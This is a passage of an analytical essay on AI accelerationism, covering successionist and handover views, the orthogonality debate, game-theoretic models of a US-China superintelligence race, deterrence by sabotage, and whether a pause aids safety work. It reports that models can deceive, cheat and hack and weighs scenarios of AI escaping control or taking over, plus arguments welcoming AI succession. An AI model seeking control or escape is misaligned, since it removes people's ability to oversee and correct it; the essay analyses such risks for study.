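3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton counts technologically enhanced humans among the possible successors, so his view is milder than the label suggests. Even if all four steps of his argument are correct, they don't show that succession would be good. He thinks people can choose how to feel about it, and he would like them to be proud, the way parents are of their children.

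Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, has not set out his view in print. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard him argue with Elon Musk at a party, reported in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page also accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring humans. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Musk is a business rival who has often retold the story, so it comes entirely from Page's opponents. Musk himself may have softened since then. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes his remark that if superintelligence reached the stars, it would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then lets the main system take over.)

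Nick Land's view is colder. Moravec's machines are heirs who remember their parents, but to Land humanity is only a "temporary host".

No survey seems to have measured how many accelerationists think like this. Teslo, a scientist and writer, says successionism doesn't seem popular or common, but she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote that. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks very few accelerationists would side with the strongest competitor whatever the result. He finds that most simply think growth is good and the danger is small.

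Most successionists could also lose by their own standards. If an AI killed everyone, kept no record of them, and spent the next billion years on something pointless, Moravec would have no heirs. Lumpenspace, a self-described Landian who commented on Grace's essay, said that doom for him would be "a boring, silent universe with no intelligence". He considers that less likely with advanced AI than without it. So he and Grace disagree partly about what would count as doom, and partly about what an AI that replaced us would do with the universe.

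### Does intelligence bring good goals with it?

lumpenspace isn't worried about pointless successors, because he sees "a very clear correlation between intelligence and worthiness of goals". Chimpanzees don't lose sleep over the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and they don't paint frescoes. If smarter creatures have better goals, something much smarter than us should have better goals than ours, and nobody needs to align it.

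In a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom denied that intelligence guarantees this. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at finding ways to achieve any given goal. An AI could plan better than any human and use that skill to make as many paperclips as possible.

The thesis is about what is possible, and it doesn't show that companies are likely to build such an AI. An accelerationist can accept the thesis and still expect that training AI on human writing will give it decent goals, but that is a claim about training methods that someone has to check.

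The chimpanzee comparison is weak evidence for lumpenspace's view. It involves two closely related primates, and a human is judging human goals to be worthier. Knight Lee asked how the comparison would look to the chimpanzees' ancestors. Their smarter descendants, humans, put chimpanzees on display and do horrible laboratory experiments on them, so the ancestors would have had good reason to want humans to be kinder.

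Land has a more ambitious argument. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself, gather resources and become more capable. Most people regard these aims as means to an end. In a 2013 blog post, "Against Orthogonality", Land argued that they are the only real goals, because a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete a mind that spends effort on anything else. He later imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee. Land thinks that if Gandhi refuses, he must trust something else more than intelligence as a guide to doing right.

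Gandhi could say that he does, because if the pill left him brilliant and cruel, his brilliance would not make the cruelty right. The argument from competition also has a gap. An AI that wanted paperclips would realise that it should first become smarter and gather resources. It could therefore improve itself as quickly as Land's ideal mind while keeping its original goal, so there is no reason to expect competition to eliminate it.

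Biology also supports Land's view less than it seems to. The commenter quetzal_rainbow pointed out that most traits that spread through a whole species are neutral, and that old viruses and mobile scraps of DNA make up about half of the human genome. Intelligence uses energy, so it spreads only when its benefits outweigh that drawback. lumpenspace answered that more intelligence always wins if other traits are equal, and quetzal_rainbow replied that other traits are never equal.

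Lumpenspace recommends a more moderate position to readers who find Land too strange. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in "The Obliqueness Thesis" (2024) that intelligence and goals are only partly independent. Someone who lived to please Zeus would need a new aim after learning that Zeus doesn't exist, but that discovery wouldn't determine what the new aim should be. If Taylor is right, a very intelligent AI may discard some confused goals, but people can't count on it to arrive at good ones.

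Even if intelligence always won, winning wouldn't make it good. Natural selection produced the smallpox virus as well as the people who eradicated it. A commenter called dirk said that if Land is right, the things dirk loves are doomed, which is a reason to be sad, not to love what destroys them. Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to infer that an outcome is right because power brought it about. He asks whether someone who worships strength would still do so if the winner put people in prison camps or was a mass of self-copying grey goo.

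Carlsmith also discusses a reason to expect worse from competition, from the blogger Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch". The most powerful competitors win, so anyone willing to give up a little goodness for a little more power gains an advantage. Carlsmith says the size of this advantage is an empirical question. Accelerationists can point out that traders who keep their promises often do better than those who cheat, and Sutton has argued that societies flourish through cooperation between people with different goals. This makes good outcomes from competition possible but not guaranteed.

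lumpenspace's last defence is that he dislikes the endless struggle too, and would welcome any alternative that could produce as much complexity. AI developers may have one, because they can choose what to train a system for instead of letting the most competitive system win. If lumpenspace wants truth and beauty, he should care a great deal whether the orthogonality thesis is true. If it is, an AI could take over and produce neither, and his side's victory would be a loss for him too. Only someone who would applaud any winner at all is safe from that.

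### Counting humans and AIs alike

Barnett thinks AIs may have goals we don't find worthy, and that those goals may matter anyway. He calls himself essentially a preference utilitarian, meaning someone who judges outcomes by how far they give beings what they want. He is also an illusionist about consciousness, which is roughly the view that the brain creates an illusion of private inner experience. So instead of asking whether an AI feels anything, he looks mainly at how complex its mind is and whether it pursues open-ended, long-term goals in the real world. An AI like that would have moral value to him even if its preferences looked bizarre to humans.

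Barnett doesn't particularly favour humans over AIs in the distant future. He says that if AI wiped us out, posterity might consist of AIs instead of disappearing. But he cares most about people alive now and in the near future, and he says it would be a tragedy if we went extinct or died from ageing. By his own standards, a catastrophe would be a huge loss, though a smaller one than for someone who thinks all future value depends on humans.

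In a comment on Grace's essay, Ryan Greenblatt granted that under preference utilitarianism, even a universe run by a paperclip-loving AI could be somewhat good. But he thought that on any plausible version of the theory, some futures would be better than others by many orders of magnitude. One unusual reason he gave is that if the universe is infinite, a preference utilitarian may have to count the wishes of distant beings who care about what happens here. He suspected Barnett of being nearly indifferent between very different futures.

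Suppose one AI fills a galaxy with paperclips, which satisfies a single mind, while another uses the same galaxy to support a trillion minds that each get most of what they want. Neither outcome includes any humans, but if every mind counts equally, the second could be nearly a trillion times better. Counting minds by their complexity might narrow the gap, but would probably not close it. An impartial person should therefore care which AI takes over.

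How much this matters for policy depends on how much value would survive a catastrophe. Take the earlier scores of 100 for a great future with fast AI and 95 for going slowly, and let f be the fraction of the great future's value that remains if AI takes over. If p is the chance of catastrophe, going fast is better when

p × (1 − f) < 5%

If nothing of value survives, f is zero and the risk has to be below 5%. If half survives, an impartial person could accept a risk of up to 10%, and if 95% survives, any risk short of certainty. But if Greenblatt is right that a typical takeover would preserve only a hundredth of the value, the limit is 5.05%, almost the same as for someone who cares only about humans.

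The score of 95 also suits people who care mainly about their own lifetimes. For a successionist who measures value over billions of years, a seven-year delay loses almost none of it, so going slowly should score very close to 100. lumpenspace says he may be far more focused on the long term than the average effective altruist. If so, he should be willing to spend decades making sure the successor is good, unless he thinks the delay would become permanent or civilisation would collapse first.

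Carlsmith raises a different worry about counting only preferences. Most of our moral rules about power grew out of conflicts between conscious people who can be hurt. Anyone who counts only preferences has to extend these rules to minds that may feel nothing and want something horrible. Barnett can reply that he has no better test, since he thinks things have value only by satisfying someone's preferences. People who think suffering is bad whatever anyone prefers will find this hard to accept, and they disagree with him about values even if they agree about everything else.

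### The handover dispute

In late 2026, the idea of a handover, which is related to successionism but milder, became a public controversy. In a handover, people survive but AI decides where civilisation goes. This counts as a catastrophe if the word includes permanent loss of human control, yet supporters regard it as one of the best possible results. Two people could therefore both promise to avoid catastrophe while one wants to prevent a handover and the other wants to bring one about.

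In a passage that Teslo quotes, Scott Alexander says that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how anyone could ever be satisfied of that. She also describes someone at a large AI laboratory who told her that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed.

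Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, calls this attitude the "silent consensus". He attacked it in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, which OpenAI published as *The Silent Consensus* with a note that the views were his own. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and decide what to invest in. If human managers only slow it down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happens across the world economy, markets may come to serve machines at least as much as people. In Ball's example, a handover can happen without anyone wanting it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that people accept the consensus because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

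Some of Dean Ball's critics share his conclusion. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* criticized him for defending human primacy without explaining what makes human life valuable. It also objected that his remedies would leave knowledge of AI with a trusted few, presumably including his employer.

OpenAI's leaders took the same side as Ball. In early November, Sam Altman wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress" (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that human empowerment is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to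 people.

The statement proposes limits that would change over time, and says developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, roughly how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called all this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a rule that requires proof of safety could stop a company if someone else judged the proof, but Downes would have a point if OpenAI judged its own proof and moved its own limits.

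Anthropic became the main target in late November. Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view, common inside the company, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The story also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will absurd. He compared government by AI to autocracy in his reply, which *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces at length. Autocrats have always claimed to decide faster and better than voters, and he thinks people should not give up self-government for efficiency even if the claim is true.

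Amodei also distinguished AI running the world from AI doing particular jobs by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favours many uses of the second kind but would limit how far AI can build its own successors without human supervision. This fits with his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

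Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objected instead that nobody voted on whether to build such AI in the first place, and argued that a company that believes in democratic control would start by asking permission.

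These statements come from companies that compete for customers and staff and that give up nothing today by rejecting handover. Mowshowitz's deeper objection, which he argues in *AI #197*, is that "handover is not the plan" isn't a plan, because once superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks worse or soon fails. He proposes not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor other AI, but he concedes that this would fail at the current pace. Mowshowitz notes that Barak has no good way to set or enforce a slower pace.

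It is unclear how many people in the field want a handover. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one, with higher support inside the AI companies, but this is one person's guess, not a survey result. If it is roughly right, the disagreement over a handover does not line up with the disagreement over how fast to develop AI. Alexander has warned about AI risk for years but would accept a handover under the right conditions, while Ball, who worked for an administration that wanted faster AI development, rejects one.

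An accelerationist who shares Andreessen's view of AI as a tool that people own and control should agree with Ball. The investor and writer Michael Parekh wants people to stay in charge, and in *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026) he looks forward to billions of AIs working for eight billion people instead of one or two AIs running everything. That would make it harder for any single system to take power, but it wouldn't remove the pressure on the company Ball describes, which hands its decisions to machines because it has competitors.

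## Does whoever builds it first win anything?

Many American officials and investors expect China to build superintelligence whatever the United States does, and they think it would be far worse for the Chinese Communist Party to control it than for Americans to. If they are right, an American slowdown would leave the danger in place and change only who ends up in charge. Moving fast would then be safer, even for someone who fears AI, so this argument can persuade people who don't care about Verdon's claims about physics or Andreessen's about markets.

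The Trump administration made winning the AI race its policy on 23 July 2025, in a plan titled "Winning the Race". The plan treats American dominance in AI as a foundation of national security, according to *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025). *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's opening claim that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". It also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who later told the armed forces that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

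Accelerationists outside government make the same case. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who had interviewed Andreessen about his manifesto, replied that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). He noted that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a route to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

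Hunter Ash, who places himself as far as possible from the safety camp, adds that nuclear arms control is a bad precedent. A country can build a nuclear bomb without using it, and its enemies can deter it with their own bombs. But Ash thinks that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back from building one would have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that the chance of doom would have to be well above 50% before restraint made sense.

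### When racing pays

Suppose a good future in which your country reaches superintelligence first scores 100. One in which your rival gets there first and keeps control of it scores 40, and a catastrophe scores 0 for both of you. Each country can race or wait, where waiting means spending extra years on safety before launch. A country that races while the other waits comes first, and if both do the same thing, each has an even chance. Assume for now that waiting removes all the danger, while a rushed system has a 10% chance of escaping its builder's control. Your score comes first in each pair:

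| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 70, 70 | 36, 90 |
| You race | 90, 36 | 63, 63 |

If your rival waits, you get 90 by racing and 70 by waiting. If your rival races, you get 63 by racing and 36 by waiting. Racing is better for you either way, and the same is true for your rival, so you both race and get 63 each, when you would have got 70 each if you had both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here accelerationists are right that slowing down alone would be a mistake.

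Now raise the chance that a rushed system escapes to 50% and change nothing else:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 70, 70 | 20, 50 |
| You race | 50, 20 | 35, 35 |

If your rival waits, racing guarantees that you come first but gets you only 50, while waiting gets you 70. If your rival races, racing gets you 35 and waiting gets you 20. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, because each side wants to do whatever the other does. On these numbers, waiting is the better choice if you think there is at least a 43% chance that your rival will wait too.

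Three estimates decide which of these games a country is in. Let p be the chance that a rushed system escapes, c the chance that a system still escapes after both countries have waited, and r the score for a rival's safe victory. Against a rival that waits, racing is better when

(1 − p) × 100 > (1 − c) × (100 + r) ÷ 2

The next table gives the value of p above which racing stops paying.

| Score for a rival's safe victory | Waiting removes all the risk | Waiting leaves 10% | Waiting leaves 20% |
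|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (a disappointment) | 10% | 19% | 28% |
| 40 (a disaster people survive) | 30% | 37% | 44% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 50% | 55% | 60% |

Ash's threshold of "well above 50%" is about right for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as everyone dying. Someone who would only regret a Chinese victory should stop racing at a risk of 10%, provided that waiting reduces the risk enough. If waiting cut a 50% risk only to 40%, racing alone would score 50 and waiting together 42, which would turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. So Barnett, who doubts that a pause would make AI much safer, could accept a high estimate of the danger and still want to race.

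*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post written partly to answer Ash, sets a much lower limit on the risk of doom at which racing is worthwhile. In its model, a pause means that nobody ever builds superintelligence. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom, racing against a rival that waits is worthwhile only when the risk is below W ÷ (W + D). That limit is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The fear of losing to China doesn't enter this calculation, because neither country builds superintelligence under a pause.

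A commenter there argued that a leader who expects to die of old age without superintelligence could be an exception, because they might see the gain from winning as far larger than the loss from doom. With Bostrom's life expectancies, the bar for such a person would again be 97%. The post's writer doubted that government leaders think about life extension, but conceded that the heads of AI companies might.

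Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, think the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be a prisoner's dilemma. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that countries will probably speed up when they think the benefit of being first exceeds the added risk. When they think the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but an agreement becomes more stable. The basic game assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AGI, so it leaves out the possibility that neither will. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) includes existential risks that accumulate over time and finds that these risks could make cooperation possible.

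### The wooden horse

Grace has argued since 2023 that AI is not clearly an arms race, and people keep replying that the companies and countries involved are plainly racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) agrees that they are, but argues that this doesn't show that building AI quickly is in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but any of them who want a prize are making a mistake.

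People use the AI race to justify imposing large risks on everyone else. They also use it to justify giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, on the assumption that nothing could make them. Both justifications require that the incentives reward racing. The fact that people are racing isn't enough, because they could be doing so by mistake, and someone might talk them out of it.

Grace illustrates this with several cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get its horse in first. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. You can't tell what is inside from how hard the next city is pulling, and she asks whether you would really be satisfied to have the biggest horse in your own town square.

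The Trojan horse comparison is biased, like her comparison with the dog on the road, because everyone knows what was in the original horse. An accelerationist could also accept the comparison and reply that if the horses do hold treasure, a city that leaves its own outside may end up paying tribute to one that didn't. And if the neighbours' horse is full of soldiers who will attack every city, a city can't protect itself by keeping its own gates shut.

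That last reply works only if a second country joining the race adds no danger. In the trust dilemma above, racing against a racing rival scored 35 and standing aside scored 20, because the risk stayed at 50% however many countries raced. If competition made both sides careless enough to push the risk above 71%, you would do better to stand aside and let the rival go first. If you scored the rival's victory at 80, a rise from 50% to 56% would be enough to make standing aside better. "They're doing it anyway" is therefore a weaker reason to race than it sounds for anyone who could accept the other side winning.

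### Cutting corners to stay in front

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small model to study how careless competing teams would get. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

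A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, µ is 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, but it becomes one point less likely to succeed in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety is 0.5, so both teams choose that level and the chance of disaster is 50%.

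If both teams can see everyone's capability, the leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the other team to undercut it. To get in front, the second team would have to set its safety below the leader's by the size of the leader's lead, which is worth doing whenever the leader's safety is greater than its lead divided by e. The leader therefore sets its safety at exactly that figure. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. With two teams the average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

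Knowing more has made everyone less safe. A leader that can see it is far ahead will relax, but one that can see a rival close behind will throw away nearly all its precautions, and close contests are common. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
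| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk a great deal, and adding teams usually increases it. A sadder result, which Armstrong and colleagues mention only in passing, is that the most capable team wins in all three versions of their model, just as it would if every team were perfectly careful. The teams' corner-cutting cancels out, so it doesn't change who wins, but it raises the chance that the winner's AI is a disaster.

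The model is very simple. Nobody in it can decline to build, sign an agreement or learn from an accident. It also assumes that precautions slow a company down, which isn't always true in practice, because customers dislike unreliable products. But the model also supports the nationalists' best reply, which is that a country should go fast now and use its lead to be safe later. A leader's safety rises with its lead, so a country that got far enough ahead could be careful and still win. With a lead of 0.9, the risk at maximum enmity falls to 10%.

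This plan is coherent, but it depends on the leader still being ahead when the time comes to slow down, and being willing to do so. It also doesn't show that going faster is the best way to get ahead. Export controls on advanced chips can widen a lead by slowing the rival, which in the model makes the leader safer just as speeding up would.

### Do leads last?

Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, who teach law, doubt that whoever builds advanced AI first wins anything, because countries would keep improving their AI indefinitely and learning from each other. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept its methods secret. Rivals could still see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable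 model four months later. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own on the answers.

Arbel and Tokson conclude that when one competitor speeds up, others often do too. They also warn that a race can be self-fulfilling, as each country takes the other's spending as evidence of a threat. They call this "hyperstition", a term from Nick Land's former collective at Warwick.

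They admit that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas much of AI is ideas and software. They also take seriously the possibility that an AI could improve itself so quickly that a small lead would become permanent, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down. (They overstate China's advantage here. China did not add more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has; it added roughly a third as much.)

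If knowledge leaks this easily, the plan to build a lead and use it to work on safety looks much weaker. Leaks also mean that a Chinese victory might not last, which moves r from 40 towards 80 and lowers the level of risk at which racing stops being worthwhile. The argument for racing holds only if a lead lasts long enough to be worth winning. If a few months' advantage is worth no more than a few months of better products, it is hard to see why a country should accept even a 5% chance of catastrophe to get it.

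An accelerationist can answer that superintelligence would be different from o1. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed. If that sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of development would fit into one year, and a rival four months behind would in effect be more than three years behind. This makes a lead worth having, but they also think losing control is the likely result in this situation.

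### The trap for whoever gets ahead

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use that last point to argue against racing. They accept the racers' two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for instance, expects "complete dominance" over countries that lack it. The second is that governments are rational, want to survive, and understand what superintelligence could do.

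If both are true, a Chinese government that saw an American project nearing completion would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent, and would have good reason to attack the data centres first. The United States could avoid an attack only if China didn't understand the danger, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. The racers' own premise implies that China understands the danger, and the data centres would be too large to hide. If China has good reason to think it can win, America may well lose.

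The military advantage would be decisive only if the AI's abilities grew too suddenly for other countries to catch up or intervene, but such sudden growth would also give its builders the least time to learn how to control it. An AI that could defeat the Chinese army could presumably defeat the American one too. Katzke and Futerman add a third danger, that even an obedient superintelligence would give a few Americans too much power.

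Katzke and Futerman's argument works well against people who want a crash programme, such as the congressional commission that proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. It is weaker against the White House plan, which emphasizes ecosystems and standards. They acknowledge that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. An accelerationist who wants American chips and software to dominate world markets can therefore agree with them, but would need a different argument for rushing to build superintelligence.

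They think the trust dilemma is the right game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those scores, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine (11%) chance that the other will, compared with 43% in the tables above. The worry that a rival might cheat is a much weaker argument for racing when the threshold is that low, but the threshold is low because they set the value of mutual restraint so high.

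They also show how a frightened government could reasonably choose to race. Suppose American leaders think their own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping their control. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they consider just as bad. Racing then looks half as dangerous as waiting. But if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, waiting would look less dangerous, even if AI itself were no safer.

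### Threats in place of trust

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, are less hopeful about agreements. They say a voluntary halt would fail because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because nobody could check whether the other side had stopped. They also reject a crash programme and consider an approach with no restrictions neither credible nor coherent.

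Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of sabotage will hold countries back instead. A government that sees a rival close to superintelligence faces ruin whether the rival loses control of the system or keeps it, so it will try to wreck the project. It might begin by spying, then quietly corrupt the training data or the model. If that failed, it could attack the cooling or power supply, or as a last resort bomb the data centre. Since every government knows this, none should try for a monopoly. The authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

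They argue that defence would be impractical because no data centre above ground can currently survive a hypersonic missile, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. To keep the stand-off stable, they want governments to agree on which acts would count as escalation, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that is only running chatbots.

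If rivals would attack whichever country was about to build superintelligence first, accelerationists who want America to race would have to explain how it would get through the last few months before it finished. But there are good reasons to doubt that threats of attack would work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. They also question whether cyberattacks would be enough. The Stuxnet computer worm broke Iranian centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

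The other danger is that a government misjudges the threat. A government that is sure of its rival's progress might be deterred, but one that suspects a secret breakthrough might strike too early. One that dismisses superintelligence as science fiction won't strike at all. Rendall and colleagues think leaders' current disbelief in superintelligence makes a preventive war less likely. But a visible leap in a rival's AI could quickly change that, they think, and so could a crisis over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

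Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials who fear falling behind to accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said that anything above a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere would be too much. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND recommend preparing for whatever happens by making the country harder to hurt, without trying to win the race or slow it.

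### Would a rival wait?

Agreements need a way to catch cheats. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about this, because political scientists have found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from civilian equipment and can check for it without exposing other secrets. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that a country could keep apart from its ordinary economy. They concede that inspection would become much harder if developers could spread training over many small sites or use far fewer chips. Companies also train their most advanced models to sell them, so inspectors may struggle to tell an ordinary product from a bid for superintelligence.

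The Armstrong model suggests that inspectors could also make both sides take more risks by revealing how close they are to each other. To avoid this, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether the code obeyed the rules. A rival would then learn little more than whether the limit was holding.

Even perfect inspection wouldn't make a country want to wait. Roussel and colleagues show why the country that is behind may be harder to persuade. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. The researchers assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning. By their formulas, when two bitter rivals are equally far along and the technology is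 fairly predictable, both race if that multiple is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does.

Now suppose one country is ahead, with an 88% chance of winning if both behave alike, and that a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning is good. If the leader pauses, the other country can raise its chances from 12% to 38% by racing, and it will. This is what accelerationists mean when they say that China wouldn't reciprocate, and on these numbers they are right. But the leader should still pause, because it keeps a 62% chance of coming first and the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to under 6%.

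That result depends on treating the race as a single decision. A leader that paused for years might lose its advantage altogether, which would weaken its reasons for pausing. The result also depends on what governments believe, and Roussel and colleagues can show only that experts, voters and some officials have become more worried since 2023. Worry hasn't always lasted once the people in office changed. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests, and Trump cancelled the order soon after he returned to the White House.

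It isn't clear that China is racing in the way Americans fear. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Alibaba's plans are real, but they don't prove that the Chinese government has staked national survival on them. If China mainly wants useful AI in its factories and offices, America could provoke it into a race by starting a crash programme to beat it.

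The two governments have begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As of early October, the next exchange was due by November. These measures don't limit what either country builds or let anyone inspect a data centre. They could still help in a trust dilemma, where each side mainly needs reasons to believe that the other would wait. But Trump also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in an announcement the same month he met Xi, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, which may have given Chinese officials reason to doubt that the US would wait.

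## Would a slowdown make AI safer?

An agreement with China, or a pause by a single company, is worth having only if people can use the extra time to make AI safer. In the discussion under Katja Grace's essay, Barnett wrote that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by a tiny amount at most, though he admitted he had said little there to justify this. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed two-year delay could halve the risk of AI seizing power.

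### Learning by building

Barnett's main reason is that safety research needs feedback. Developers train a model, people use it, and it fails in ways nobody predicted. The developers then change the training and see whether that fixes the problem in the next model. He thinks a pause would interrupt this loop.

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, supported the same argument with history. She treated the years before OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an accidental pause. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy on LessWrong, and occasionally ran toy experiments. She judged the results poor. She also considered alignment and capabilities almost inseparable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both more obedient and more useful, so a ban on improving models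 could stop much of the work on aligning them.

Barnett likewise thinks that LessWrong's theoretical research has done almost nothing to make existing AI safe. Greenblatt replied that the field has moved on. Among the forum's 32 highest-rated AI posts of 2024, he counted about seven reports of experiments and no theoretical research. (Habryka thought he was defining theory too narrowly.)

The history is good evidence against pausing before there is anything to study, but much weaker evidence against pausing now. Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023. He thinks slowing down then to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he says today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, which makes them worth studying. If companies stopped training more capable models, researchers could still study all the existing ones. Greenblatt would also let companies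 keep selling those models and make them cheaper and faster, so users would keep finding their faults.

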